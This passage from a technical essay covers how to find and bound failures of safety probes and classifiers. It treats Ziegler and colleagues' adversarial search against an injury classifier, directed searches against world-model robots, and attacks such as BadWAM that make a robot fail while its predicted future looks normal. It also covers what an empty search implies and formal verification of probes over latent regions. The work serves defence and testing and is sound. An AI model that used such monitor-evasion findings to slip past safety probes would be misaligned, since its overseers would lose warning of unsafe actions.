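|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test could not detect the improvement. Both classifiers missed fewer than one injury in 1,000, although a contractor could find errors in one of them twice as fast as in the other. Their very strict threshold kept the miss rate this low but also rejected about a quarter of the harmless texts.

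The remaining failures seemed less serious. The worst of ten sampled examples that fooled the original classifier described a character losing a hand, while the corresponding example for the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead. This evidence is thin because only one researcher rated the examples, though without knowing which classifier each had fooled. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining faults had probably been there from the start.

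When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries that it missed. The contractors' search time of 26 minutes therefore depends on their skill as well as on the classifier's robustness. Doubling the search time is also a small obstacle for a planner, which can consider twice as many candidates.

Ziegler and colleagues needed people to label every example, because no program could determine whether a sentence described an injury. For most robot predicates, a simulator can label the examples instead.

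### Searches against world models and robots

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a search of this kind against a failure probe on a world model's latent states. *PROWL* is probably the closest, but it searches for prediction errors whether or not they affect safety.

Related work searches for failures in parts of the system other than the probe. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for attacks on agents that use world models. In Atari games and simulated control, it found stronger attacks than random search did. In *Not an Accident* (2026), a directed search found nearly twice as many failures of robot safety filters as random search did.

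*BadWAM* (2026) comes closer to the problem of imagined latents. It searches for attacks that make a robot fail while its predicted future still looks normal, so a probe on that future could give no warning. The researchers did not run these attacks on a physical robot because they could not limit the possible damage in advance.

Others search for failures in a model, then carefully confirm selected ones on hardware. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video world model predicted that a robot told to grab a red block quickly would touch a person's hand. The researchers recreated their scenes with real props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviour. This procedure will miss failures that the world model does not predict.

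*RedVLA* (2026) trains a safety guard on the failures it finds. On real robot arms, two policies that succeeded in over 90 percent of ordinary trials grasped a knife or knocked over cups in more than 80 percent of trials after the researchers added these objects to the scene. The guard protects against a policy's failures, so how easily a search could fool the guard itself is a separate question.

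### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed failure proves that the probe can miss an unsafe state, if the simulator and the label are correct. It doesn't show how often the probe misses them.

An empty search is harder to interpret. For the 82 starts where Lee and colleagues found no near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Suppose engineers think there is a chance h that a reachable miss exists, and that their search would find it with probability q. After an empty search, the chance that one exists is

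h(1 − q) / (1 − hq)

If h is 50 percent, a strong search (q = 90 percent) lowers it to 9 percent, while a weak one (q = 10 percent) lowers it only to 47 percent.

Engineers can estimate q by planting faults. They could train 20 copies of the probe, each with the labels reversed for one kind of failure, such as stacks that clip a shelf. If the search finds 18 of the 20 faults, q is roughly 90 percent for faults like these, but it could be much lower for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. The search should be at least as strong as the planner the robot will use, since a planner can reach states the probe gets wrong even if it isn't designed to search for them.

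A search that finds no states the probe gets wrong doesn't by itself give a failure rate. The confidence limits for a test without misses assume that unsafe states are drawn independently from one policy, and a directed search doesn't sample states that way. To estimate a failure rate from the search, engineers would need to know how likely it was to choose each state, as Uesato and colleagues did.

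### Proof over a region of latents

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input in a region. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes the usual form of the property to be proved, which is a condition on the inputs and a condition that the output must then meet. For a probe, the property could be that it labels every latent near a recorded unsafe latent c as "unsafe".

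With a linear probe, this takes one line of arithmetic. If each number in the latent may differ from c by at most r, and the probe has weights wᵢ, the highest score in the region is

p(c) + r Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose p(c) is −2 and the absolute weights add up to 40. With r at 0.04, the highest score in the region is −0.4, so the probe flags every latent there. With r at 0.06, the highest score is +0.4, at a corner of the region, and the probe classifies that latent as safe. If r covers the world model's recent prediction error, as the radius in Cao and Bansal's filter is meant to, the proof also holds for imagined latents that are wrong by that much.

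A probe with hidden layers is harder to verify because simple bounds on each unit ignore how the units move together. For example, a network with two identical units, h₁ = h₂ = max(0, z), and a score of h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 always scores −0.5. But for z between 0 and 1, a verifier that treats the units separately can only show that the score lies between −1.5 and +0.5. If it splits the range into four equal parts, the upper bound in each falls to −0.25, which proves that the score is negative across the whole range. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) speeds up this kind of splitting by discarding inputs already proven safe, and proposes possible counterexamples where the proof fails.

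Splitting takes far more computation in many dimensions. Halving the range of each of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers would create about 6 × 10⁵⁷ regions, so a verifier has to choose carefully which ones to split. Verifying a small probe may still be feasible, but verifying the world model, the planner and the probe together is much harder. Lee and colleagues note that formal methods often require a simplified model of the system. A search can test the full system in a simulator but generally can't prove that no failure exists.

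Even a complete proof about the probe covers only latent vectors, not the physical states they represent. If a verifier proved that the probe flags every latent near those of the recorded leaning stacks, the probe would still miss a leaning stack on the loading ramp whose latent matched that of an upright stack. A counterexample found in latent space may also match no state that can actually occur, in which case it poses no threat.

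*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a decoder that maps latents to images, then verifies the decoder and controller as one network. The result covers every image the decoder produces from the chosen latent region. It doesn't cover the view from a ramp, for example, if the decoder never learned to produce that view.
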